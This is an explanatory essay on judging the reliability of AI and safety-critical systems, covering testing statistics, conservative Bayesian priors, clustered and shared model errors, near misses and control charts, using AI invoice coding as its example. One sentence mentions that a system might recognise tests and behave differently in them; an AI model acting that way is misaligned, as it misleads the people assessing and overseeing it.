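For some systems, no feasible amount of testing can show that they are reliable enough. In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, and separately Ricky Butler and George Finelli, made this argument about software whose failure could kill people. A common target for critical aircraft systems is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand systems running day and night. Engineers therefore also need other evidence, such as the system's design and proofs that parts of it work correctly.

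Self-driving cars have become the standard example. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing three by that rate shows that the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Reported injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would support the same claim about injuries.

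It takes much more driving to show that the cars are safer than human drivers. If they were 20% safer, demonstrating this would take 11 billion miles for deaths and 161 million for injuries. These figures allow for some crashes and give the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If the cars were only 5% safer, the figure for deaths would rise to 215 billion miles. Small improvements are hard to detect for the same reason that a few hundred invoices aren't enough to tell a good system from a very good one.

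Ten years later, Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, has come close to the 275 million miles needed to show that its cars match human drivers on deaths. It had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. According to Waymo's own analysis, its cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas. That is about 180 crashes instead of more than 1,000. Chance would change a count of 180 by only about 25 in either direction, so it cannot explain the gap.

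The remaining doubt about injuries concerns the comparison with humans. Waymo had to estimate how many human crashes go unreported, and its benchmark leaves out freeways. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covering about 50 million of the company's miles, came to a similar conclusion. It counted crashes that people would normally report to the police and found 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports an 81% reduction for crashes with injuries. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's overall crash rate was slightly higher than the human rate. Still, the evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people on the streets where they operate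 is now very good.

The same miles show much less about deaths. The 2013 national rate implies about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard for matching human drivers. Showing a 20% improvement would take 11 billion miles, about 40 times as many. The national rate also isn't quite the right comparison, because it includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

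There is, however, indirect evidence that Waymo's cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes in a category that combines deaths and serious injuries, or about three where the benchmark implies 58. If its serious crashes turn fatal about as often as those of human drivers, its cars must also cause fewer deaths. That assumption about how the cars fail is plausible, but more miles of data on minor crashes would not test it. Data like these could also miss a rare software fault that causes one terrible crash.

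Managers who use AI to process invoices face a milder version of the problem. They can use common, cheap errors to learn about rare, expensive ones only when the two have similar causes. An AI that misreads supplier names may well choose the wrong cost centre and pay the wrong company. But if no one has yet sent a forged invoice, a perfect record on cost centres is little evidence that the AI would avoid the expensive error of paying one.

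### A prior that the managers can defend

The rule of three gives no credit for anything the managers knew before they began checking, such as how well the same software had worked at other firms. Bayesian methods can use this knowledge, but a complete prior requires a probability for every possible error rate, and few managers could justify one. Conservative Bayesian inference asks them for much less. In the version that Zhao, Salako and their co-authors applied to self-driving cars, the procedure has four steps:

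1. The assessors state a limited belief that they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident the error rate is no higher than 0.1%.
2. They choose the claim they want to support, for example that the error rate is no higher than 1%.
3. Among all the priors that agree with their stated belief, they find the one that leaves the claim with the lowest probability after the clean run.
4. They use this least favourable prior to work out how many correct outputs they need.

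The third step is manageable because, although infinitely many priors agree with the belief, the least favourable one has a simple form here. It puts the whole 90% on an error rate of exactly 0.1%, the highest that the belief allows. Any lower rate would make the clean run more probable, so the run would support the claim more strongly. The prior puts the other 10% on an error rate just above 1%, which violates the claim but makes a clean run more probable than a higher rate would.

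The prior odds in favour of the claim are 9 to 1, and by Bayes' rule each correct output multiplies the odds by 0.999/0.99. Reaching a probability of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 83 correct outputs.

| Confidence before testing that the error rate is at most 0.1% | Correct outputs needed for 95% confidence that it is at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 569 |
| 50% | 326 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires about 300 correct outputs, whatever the managers believed beforehand. Conservative inference can require more or fewer, depending on which prior beliefs they can defend. The last row shows how much the result can depend on the prior. Managers who are already 95% confident that the error rate is at most 0.1% need no further evidence that it is at most 1%, so they need very good reasons for that confidence.

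For self-driving cars, the numbers are larger but the pattern is the same. Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles without a death would give assessors 95% confidence that a company's cars are at least as safe as human drivers, if the company aims for a death rate a hundred times lower than theirs. Assessors who are 90% confident before road testing that the company has met its target need 69 million miles. Those who are only 10% confident need 476 million. RAND's figure of 275 million miles lies between the two.

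The method also limits how strong a claim managers can make. If their only stated belief concerns an error rate of 0.1%, the method can never support a claim of a lower rate, even after 30,000 correct outputs, when the rule of three gives 0.01%. One of the priors consistent with their belief gives lower rates a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise a probability of zero. Managers can state a further belief about lower error rates if they can justify it, which is how the method's defenders would answer the objection that it is too cautious.

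A prior that is cautious for one claim may be too optimistic for another, so a firm that changes its question has to redo the calculation. After 300 correct outputs, if the claim is that the error rate is at most 1%, the least favourable place for the doubtful 10% is just above 1%. If the managers instead want the highest average error rate they should expect, the least favourable place is about 0.45%. A system with that rate makes fewer errors than one just above 1%, but it is much more likely to have produced 300 correct outputs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, work out the least favourable prior for a third claim, that the next *m* uses will all go well.

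### When more success means less confidence

The calculations so far assume that errors are independent, meaning that an error on one invoice doesn't make an error on another more likely. In practice, errors often cluster. If a supplier changes the layout of its invoices, for example, the AI may misread all of them until somebody notices. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make conclusions from a clean run far too optimistic.

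*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) illustrates how much correlation between tests can matter. In one of its examples, software passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessors are certain that the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 0.0047%. If they allow a 0.35% chance that failures cluster, the 99% bound rises to 10%, roughly 2,000 times as high.

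The model behind these results shows how such a small doubt can have such a large effect. It has two quantities, the overall error rate and the probability that one error is followed by another. If they are equal, the outputs are independent, and if the second is higher, errors cluster. In the extreme case, an error is always followed by another, so a run is either all correct or all wrong. A system like this with an overall error rate of 1% would produce a clean run 99% of the time, however long the run was, and further correct outputs would be no evidence against the system being like this.

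Long runs of correct outputs are evidence against ordinary good systems, because even a good system should make an error sooner or later. Suppose the managers are 90% confident that the error rate is at most 0.1%, allow a 1% chance that errors cluster in this extreme way, and put the remaining 9% on a system with independent errors and an error rate just above 1%. The table gives the resulting probability that the error rate is at most 1%. The middle column uses the least favourable prior, which puts the whole 90% on exactly 0.1%, and the last column uses a milder one that spreads the 90% evenly between 0% and 0.1%.

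| Correct outputs, with no errors | Least favourable prior | Milder prior |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 500 | 98% | 99% |
| 3,000 | 82% | 97% |
| 5,000 | 38% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 90% |

At first the clean run raises confidence, because it makes an independent error rate above 1% less likely. Confidence then falls as the run becomes implausibly long for a system with independent errors. A system with an error rate of 0.1% should make about five errors in 5,000 invoices, and would make none less than 1% of the time. Under the clustering hypothesis, a clean run still has a 99% probability, so that hypothesis becomes more likely with every correct output. Confidence falls more slowly under the milder prior, which includes systems with error rates near zero that could also produce a very long clean run. But it still falls, so the effect is not just a result of extreme caution.

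In the middle column, 10,000 correct invoices show that the managers' stated beliefs were too weak to support their claim. They don't prove that the system is bad. If the managers can defend 90% confidence that a system is entirely free of faults, further success no longer undermines their confidence. With the same 1% doubt about clustering, their confidence rises towards a limit of about 99%. Salako and Zhao think such a belief can be reasonable for the simple protection software of a nuclear reactor, but not for self-driving cars, which depend on machine learning. It would also be hard to defend for an AI that codes invoices. Salako and Zhao therefore advise assessors to gather enough other evidence before testing, since testing cannot make up for its absence.

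Clustering can come from how the outputs are tested and checked rather than from the AI. The test cases may all have been easy, or the answers used as ground truth may contain a mistake. If the clerks check each invoice only by looking at the AI's suggested code and agreeing with it, they could produce a clean run of any length. Test results are also weaker evidence about ordinary use if the system can recognise tests and behave differently in them.

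It follows, as Salako and Zhao show, that a clean run can sometimes justify less confidence than a run with a few failures. If errors clustered perfectly, a run would contain only errors or only correct outputs. A single error among thousands of correct outputs therefore rules out perfect clustering, which no number of correct outputs alone could do. The assessors may still suspect milder clustering, but further correct outputs count against that, and with enough of them confidence can approach 100%. In an accounts department, an error that a clerk finds also shows that the clerks' checks can catch errors, though an error planted as a test would show this more cheaply.

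Each failure still means that assessors need considerably more correct outputs to support the same claim, and consecutive failures are worse than isolated ones. If assessors start out too confident that errors cluster, a few isolated failures can leave their claim unsupported no matter how long they keep testing. The kind of failure also matters. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a self-driving car needs to intervene, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real danger. When the records showed that a failure had occurred but not which kind, assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even if they tried to interpret the missing details cautiously.

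## What a single error shows

Suppose a clerk checks an invoice against the ground truth and finds that the AI chose the wrong tax category. If this is the first invoice anyone has checked, the error raises the probability that the system is faulty from 5% to 51%. If the clerks have already checked 200 invoices and found no errors, the same error raises it to only about 2%.

In both cases the error multiplies the odds of a fault by 20. But the odds it multiplies are different, because each earlier correct output has already multiplied them by about 0.981. After *n* correct outputs and one error,

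odds of a fault = 1/19 × 0.981<sup>*n*</sup> × 20.

With 50 correct outputs, 0.981<sup>50</sup> is 0.38, so the odds are 0.40 to 1 and the probability is 29%. With 200 correct outputs, 0.981<sup>200</sup> is about 0.02, and the odds fall to 0.023 to 1.

| Correct outputs before the error | Probability of a fault just before the error | Probability just after it | Expected error rate after it |
|---|---|---|---|
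| 0 | 5% | 51% | 1.07% |
| 50 | 2% | 29% | 0.65% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 2.2% | 0.14% |

In this example one error cancels about 156 correct outputs, since 0.981<sup>156</sup> is roughly 1/20. A manager with 200 correct outputs and one error should therefore worry less about a fault than before any outputs were checked. This assumes the clerks know the right answer for every invoice. If their checks catch only 70% of errors, the clean record is weaker evidence, and the probability of a fault becomes 35% after 50 clean checks and 7% after 200.

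### Why the first error doubles the estimate

One error in a long record may barely change the estimated error rate in absolute terms but raise it a lot in relative terms, so people who say the error hardly matters and people who say it matters a great deal can both be right. After 20 correctly processed invoices, Laplace's rule estimates the error rate at 1/22, or 4.5%, and an error on the next invoice raises this to 2/23, or 8.7%. After 2,000 correct invoices, an error raises the estimate from 0.05% to 0.10%. The estimate roughly doubles in both cases, but over 10,000 invoices the first increase means about 415 more expected errors and the second about five.

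One error in 3,000 invoices raises the 95% upper bound on the error rate from 0.1% to about 0.16%, and the clerks need roughly 1,740 more correct outputs to bring it back to 0.1%. A manager budgeting for losses should look at the absolute change, about 0.06 percentage points, while one who has promised the auditors an error rate below some limit should look at the relative change, about 60%.

The doubling comes from the rule's uniform prior, which counts as one imaginary error, so the first real error makes two. The Jeffreys prior counts as half an error, so the first real error triples the estimate. If the prior contains *a* errors, one more multiplies the estimate by about (*a* + 1)/*a*. Suppose the managers know that the same software made ten errors in 10,000 similar invoices at other firms, and they treat those invoices as their own. One new error then raises their estimate from 0.1%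 to 0.11%. If they had known only of one error in 1,000 invoices, it would have raised the estimate from 0.1% to 0.2%. Knowing about more past errors therefore reduces the relative effect of a new one, but a long run of successes alone does not.

A single failure can roughly double the testing needed to support a reliability claim. Salako and Muhammad, in their 2025 analysis of conservative assessments, consider a claim that software will handle its next 46 uses correctly with a probability of 99%. Starting from a uniform prior, supporting this claim takes 4,602 uses without a failure. If one use fails, it takes 9,229 uses in total, and each further failure adds about 4,600. They also tried conservative priors that kept only a few facts about the uniform prior, such as the probability it gives to a failure rate below one in 10,000. In that version, the requirement started much higher, at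 46,861 uses, and the first failure raised it by only 12%, to 52,320.

Salako and Muhammad cite an argument by Littlewood and Wright that, after a fault is corrected, it is more cautious to keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume the correction changed nothing than to restart the count from zero. If the failure came on use 1,000, restarting would end testing after 5,602 uses instead of 9,229. The cautious approach is probably too strict for an accounts department that can test the correction directly. It makes more sense when the department has only a vendor's word that the problem has gone away.

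### When one error should count heavily

These calculations assume that the managers expected to see errors of this kind now and then. An error that they thought impossible has a much larger effect. Suppose the managers are 90% confident that the AI never miscodes a domestic invoice, and otherwise consider every error rate equally likely. After 3,000 correct outputs, their estimate of the error rate is about one in 81 million. Nearly all of their confidence comes from the belief that the AI is free of faults. A single error disproves that belief and raises the estimate to one in 1,500, the same estimate they would have reached from a uniform prior.

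Salako and Muhammad's conservative method gives an even harsher result when assessors have stated only how confident they are that the software has no faults. One failure then lowers the probability they can guarantee for any future success to zero, and no number of later successes will raise it. This happens because the least favourable prior can put all the remaining probability on software that nearly always fails. To avoid this, assessors need fallback beliefs they can defend. In one of the paper's examples, they are 90% confident that the software is fault-free, give another 9% to failure rates of up to one in a million, and give 0.9% to rates between that and one in 100,000. Their confidence that the next 10,000 uses will all go well can approach 100% as long as nothing fails, but it can never exceed 90.5% after a failure. If the fallback beliefs allow failure rates of up to one in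 1,000, that limit drops below 0.01%.

A severe error can raise the estimated loss far more than it raises the estimated error rate. Suppose the log contains five errors that cost $2,000 each, and the sixth costs $100,000. The estimated error rate rises by about a fifth, but the loss over the same invoices goes from $10,000 to $110,000. One such error is weak evidence of how often others will follow. It does show that $2,000 was the wrong average to plan with, though the managers don't yet know the right one. An error doesn't deserve extra weight just because it looks silly, however strongly people react to it.

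An error also deserves more weight if it reveals a systematic defect. Suppose the firm receives 40 credit notes a month from foreign suppliers. If ten clerks share the work equally and one misunderstands the tax rule for these notes, four will be wrong. An AI that makes the same mistake will get all 40 wrong, because every copy of the software runs the same model. The managers therefore need to find out whether the wrong tax category was an isolated slip.

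### Telling a slip from a defect

The sample log entry for invoice 48213 shows that on 3 March the AI gave a foreign supplier's credit note the wrong tax category. In the eleven weeks before the supplier's query on 19 May, the AI coded about 100 similar credit notes. If all of them are wrong and each costs $2,000, the firm has lost about $200,000 instead of $2,000.

The managers can investigate in five steps, starting with the cheapest.

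| Step | Result that points to an isolated slip | Result that points to a systematic defect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rerun the same invoice, say ten times | The error hardly ever returns | The error returns in most runs, or in a steady minority |
| 2. Change details that should not matter | The AI codes every version correctly | The error persists, or comes and goes with one detail |
| 3. Test similar invoices with known answers | Errors are no more common than elsewhere | Several of the similar invoices are wrong |
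| 4. Search past outputs for the same fault | The search finds no others | The search finds more, perhaps all since one update |
| 5. Ask why the checks missed it | A check that usually catches such errors missed this one | No existing check could have caught it |

The managers can learn a lot from even one rerun. Suppose a slip would recur in 2% of runs and a defect in 90%. If the error returns, the odds of a defect are multiplied by 45, and if it doesn't, the odds of a slip go up almost tenfold. But some defects are intermittent. If the AI miscodes an invoice 30% of the time, it will still get three reruns in a row right about a third of the time, and ten in a row only 3% of the time. The rerun also has to use the model version recorded in the log. If the vendor has updated the software since March, a correct answer in May shows only that the new version can code this invoice.

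Some AI errors appear on one attempt and not on the next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on web research and customer service tasks, running each task five times with randomness set to zero where the settings allowed. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on another attempt. Other errors recur. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models had to follow paths through images and answer with a sequence of colours. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, although a huge number of wrong sequences was possible.

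If a clerk reruns the invoice and gets the same code, the code may still be wrong. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three models selected genes from experimental data and gave nearly the same answer every time they received the same query. Some of these stable answers shared no genes with the results of the standard statistical method.

In the second step, the managers change one detail at a time, such as the supplier's name, the date or the wording of the description. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models on questions that loan officers ask about bank statements, used a similar method in one experiment. It inserted deposits that differed only in the payer's name and asked the models which ones could be of foreign origin. The models flagged 16% of deposits with English names and 74% of those with non-English names. They flagged 92% of deposits with Arabic,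 Hindi and Chinese names in their own scripts, and 53% when the same names were in Latin letters. A loan officer who saw just one of these mistakes might easily have taken it for a one-off slip.

An error that disappears after a small change isn't necessarily a slip, because the change may have removed the trigger. The managers should restore the original detail and see whether the error comes back. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) treats errors that shift with a prompt's wording as a sign that the system is reacting to surface form rather than content. Rabanser and colleagues found this weakness in many models when they reworded each task's instructions in five ways, though most of the models performed well when data formats changed or tools failed.

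Some triggers are very narrow. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to produce about 100,000 versions of each. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's failures came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. Another model multiplied 35 by 43 wrongly, and 81% of its failures on that problem involved the number 35. Replacing 2/7 with another fraction would usually have made the error disappear without fixing the defect. The researchers tested three small models and counted a failure only when most of several runs were wrong. This filters out random errors, so failures in single runs would be less concentrated on particular numbers.

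The third step is to have the AI code similar invoices whose correct codes the firm already knows. Thirty correct results would rule out, with 95% confidence, a defect that affects 10% or more of such invoices. If errors turn up, the managers can look for what the errors have in common and test more invoices of that kind. Kim and colleagues automated this process. Their method draws a sample, records which values the failures share, draws those values more often in the next round, and corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates the overall failure rate. At best it needed 1/156 as many runs as random sampling for an equally precise estimate, but for some problems it needed almost as many.

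Toles and colleagues measured how often errors recur on similar cases. They wrote two sets of documents for each question and desired answer, and compared the models' results. The most accurate model was 10.7 times as likely to err on the second set when it had erred on the first as when it had answered correctly. For the other models, the ratios ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. The researchers conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from consistent false beliefs rather than chance.

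The ratios don't fully support that conclusion. A model that always gets 80% of the questions right and tosses a coin on the rest holds no false beliefs, yet an error on one version would still make an error on the other nine times as likely as a correct answer would. The ratios do show that errors cluster on certain questions, which a manager needs to know whatever the cause. Rerunning the same documents would help distinguish guessing from false beliefs, because a model would change its answers if it were guessing and repeat them if it were mistaken.

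Errors with the same cause may also look different. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), language models wrote programs to work out which values on a grid were connected. Thirty-four partly correct programs failed in 16 patterns, but most failed because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored its layout. In an invoice log, a wrong tax category and a wrong cost centre may both come from the AI misreading the supplier's country, so the managers should group errors by cause where they can find one.

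The managers should next check the 100 credit notes from the past eleven weeks. They should leave out the one that prompted the search, since they already knew it was wrong, and compare the error rate among the rest with the overall rate. If the overall rate is 0.1%, three more errors would occur by chance in fewer than one in 5,000 such searches. If it is 2%, they would occur in about a third of searches, so they would be weak evidence of a particular problem with credit notes. The managers should also check the dates, because errors that all follow one software update suggest that the update caused them. If a hundred wrong credit notes share one cause, they should be counted as one defect rather than as a hundred independent pieces of evidence.

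Finally, the managers should ask why their own checks failed. If a clerk looked at the credit note and missed the error, that alone is unremarkable, since the clerks in the example miss three errors in ten. The managers could give them ten similar credit notes with the same mistake. With a 70% catch rate, the clerks would pass all ten less than once in 100,000 trials, so if they do, their checks don't catch this kind of error. The clerks' guidance may have the tax rule wrong, or the firm may be checking the AI with a second one that makes the same mistake.

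### Errors that different models share

A second model is not a fully independent check, even if it comes from another company, because it may make the same error as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of such shared errors, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Agreement was higher between models from the same company. It was also higher between more accurate models, even when they had nothing else in common.

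Part of this agreement arises because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, adjusted for this by using the other models in their sample to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. They scored agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (the maximum possible). They tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and used a compression program to measure how much structure the models' writing shared on unrelated prompts. Pairs with the most shared structure scored 0.167 on average, and pairs with the least scored 0.086. Choosing models that write very differently may therefore reduce the overlap, though the researchers observed a correlation and did not test such a choice. The low scores also offer a firm little reassurance, because they deliberately leave out most of the effect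 of tempting wrong answers. If every model tends to pick the same wrong tax category, a second model will miss the first one's error.

The pattern also appears in professional work. In *ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026), doctors graded seven AI systems on 32 real patient cases, most with X-rays or other images. All seven failed the same 11 cases, whereas independent errors at the same failure rates would have produced about six such cases. On one hip X-ray, every system missed the same second fracture. The doctors had picked cases they expected to mislead the systems, so the results exaggerate how often this would happen with ordinary patients. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the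 best single model. Weak models in the vote could explain some of that gap, but on 98.4% of questions at least one model chose the right answer, and it was often outvoted.

Forecasting errors show a similar overlap. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figure comes from earlier research, presumably on different questions, and surprising events raise the correlation by making all forecasters wrong at once.

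*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) studies the use of agreement between models to judge answers. Four models from different families were never unanimously wrong on 530 maths problems. On 198 difficult science questions they were unanimously wrong six times, but two of those were grading mistakes. In the other four cases, the models had made the same assumption. On one chemistry problem, for example, they all gave the energy per mole when the question's answer was per gram. Comparing answers from different model families seems to be a good way to catch careless arithmetic, but it can't catch a convention that all the models share.

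Tax rules are full of conventions, which two models may get wrong in the same way. Suppose the second model is wrong on half of the invoices that the first one miscodes, and chooses the same wrong code in 60% of those cases. Then the models will agree on 30% of the first model's errors, and the second model will catch only 70%, no better than a clerk. If their errors were independent, it would catch more than 98%. Systematic defects will also be overrepresented among the missed errors, because two models are unlikely to make the same random slip. A firm that uses a second model to measure the error rate would underestimate it, because it wouldn't count the errors the models share. Kim, Garg and their co-authors found this when they used one model to grade others. It marked wrong answers as correct whenever it would have given them itself, and so overstated the accuracy of models weaker than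 itself.

Copies of the same model have far more in common than different models do. If another firm reports that its software miscodes foreign credit notes, managers using the same version should treat the report almost as if the error had happened in their own office. A report about a rival product is weaker evidence, but it is still a good reason to run a few test invoices.

### Near misses

In the credit note case, the supplier happened to ask about the invoice. If the supplier had asked before the firm filed its tax return, the error would have cost almost nothing, and the managers might have ignored it. But such luck isn't evidence that the system is sound. If a supplier is equally likely to notice an error in time whichever kind of system made it, the likelihood ratio is still 20, the same as for an error that cost $2,000.

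People usually judge a near miss much as they judge a success. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only chance prevented a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both clearly higher than the one whose project failed. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not.

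Taking reassurance from a near miss need not be a mistake. A near miss is evidence about both how often errors occur and how often they do harm. If ten errors all turn out to be harmless, that is some evidence that errors of this kind usually are. Starting from a uniform prior, Laplace's rule would put the chance that the next error does harm at 1/12, or about 8%, down from 1/2. That is still not negligible, and each new near miss also raises the estimate of how often errors occur. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that their participants were mostly not reasoning this way. Near misses made the danger feel smaller to them without necessarily changing the probability they gave to a failure.

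Their work grew out of the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. According to a summary by INFORMS, the journal's publisher, foam had regularly struck shuttles during earlier launches, but those missions had succeeded. A record of only successes and failures omits such warnings. *Evaluating Failures and near Misses in Human Spaceflight History*, a NASA study, points out that a programme with many near misses can look more reliable than a healthy one with a single unusual failure. A firm that compared two AI products by counting only the errors that cost it money could make the same mistake.

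How people describe a near miss seems to affect what they do next. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) examines decisions about hurricanes, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took fewer precautions, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more. The pattern held for people with different levels of expertise.

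Managers may have some influence over this. NASA recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of a project, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. An accounts department could start by grading each error in its log by what it would have cost if nobody had happened to notice. The credit note would then get the same grade whether the supplier rang before or after the tax return.

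## Telling a change in reliability from chance

All the estimates so far treat the checked invoices as one record of one system. That is reasonable only while the software, the invoices and how staff use the software stay the same. Managers therefore need to know what makes a record out of date and how to notice an unannounced change.

### What makes a record out of date

The most obvious cause of a change in reliability is a new version of the model. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, to make its answers shorter and less flattering, but kept the same name. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT gratis responde más corto y adula menos, pero cometió más errores* (2026), the new version made more factual errors than the 7 October version on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than the earlier August model. Plus and Pro subscribers get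 the updated model only after using up their messages to the main one, so their model can change in the middle of a working day.

An update can also improve one kind of work and harm another. Futurism's *Sam Altman Says Oops* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that GPT-5.2 was worse at writing because the company had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding. A vendor's claim of higher overall accuracy is therefore weak evidence about accuracy on tax categories.

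Quality can change even when the model doesn't. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, were the same throughout. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* blames three changes to the surrounding product:

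| Change | In effect | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| A bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in resumed sessions | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour |
| An instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests, partly because it affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A customer whose log recorded the model's name but not its settings would have seen no change.

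Faults in a provider's infrastructure can have the same effect. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and sent 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got many bad answers while others noticed nothing. Another bug appeared after engineers removed an old workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem. This bug could make the same prompt work on one request and fail on the next, so a single rerun could easily have missed it. The company declared the incident resolved on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared.

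The change may also come from the customer. An accounts department might rewrite its instructions to the AI, connect it to a new supplier database or buy a company with unfamiliar invoices. Staff may give the AI harder work because it has done well on easy work. The AI in the earlier example miscodes 0.1% of routine invoices and 10% of unusual ones. With 500 unusual invoices among 10,000, its overall error rate is 0.6%. If staff then replace 1,000 of the routine invoices with unusual ones they used to code by hand, the rate rises to 1.6%, although the software is as good as before.

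A change of model can greatly affect the managers' estimate. If the clerks have found 200 invoices correct, an error on the next one raises the probability of a fault to only about 2%. But if the vendor has just replaced the model and the old checks are no evidence about the new one, the probability returns to the managers' initial 5%, and the same error raises it to 51%.

### Routine variation and special causes

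Vendors don't announce every change, and some don't know about faults in their own systems. Anthropic found the first complaints in both 2025 and 2026 hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Manufacturers have long faced the same problem. In the 1920s Walter Shewhart, who worked on quality control at Bell Labs, distinguished the routine variation of a stable process (common causes) from variation caused by a change (a special cause). His control chart plots a measurement over time, with limits that routine variation will rarely cross.

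Suppose the clerks compare 1,000 randomly chosen invoices a month with the ground truth. A sound system will average one error a month, but the monthly count will vary:

| Errors found in a month | Share of months, if the system stays sound |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 6% |
| 4 or more | 2% |

When a system averages one error a month, a rise from none one month to three the next is well within routine variation. Four or more errors in a month are unusual enough to justify looking for a cause, though a sound system still has about a one in five chance of at least one such month in a year. If the firm keeps ten charts for ten kinds of invoice, each with the same average, at least one chart will reach four in about 17% of months. The conventional limit is slightly stricter. It requires a count more than three standard deviations above the average, which here means five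 or more errors. That occurs by chance in about 0.4% of months.

Managers can mistake routine variation for a special cause, or a special cause for routine variation. The Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)* calls the first mistake tampering. W. Edwards Deming, the statistician who popularised Shewhart's ideas, used a funnel to demonstrate the harm it does. He dropped marbles through the funnel onto a sheet of paper with a target, and they scattered around the target by chance. One strategy is to leave the funnel where it is, and another is to move it to correct for each miss, for example 3 cm to the left if a marble stops 3 cm to the right.

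Correcting after every marble makes the results worse. After each adjustment, the funnel is off target by exactly the last marble's chance deviation, in the opposite direction. The next miss combines that deviation with the new marble's own. Because the two are independent, the variance (the average squared miss) doubles, and the typical miss grows by a factor of √2, or about 41%. A simulation by the software vendor SPC for Excel found a 40% increase. It is better to drop many marbles without moving the funnel, find their average position, and correct once if the average is off target.

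In an accounts department, tampering might mean adding a line to the AI's instructions after every wrong code. Unlike moving the funnel, adding an instruction doesn't reverse the last error, and some instructions help. But a new instruction can also do harm elsewhere. Anthropic had tested its two-sentence request for shorter answers for several weeks before a broader set of evaluations revealed the damage. Each edit also makes the existing record less relevant. A manager who changes the instructions every fortnight may never collect enough checks on any one version to know whether it is good.

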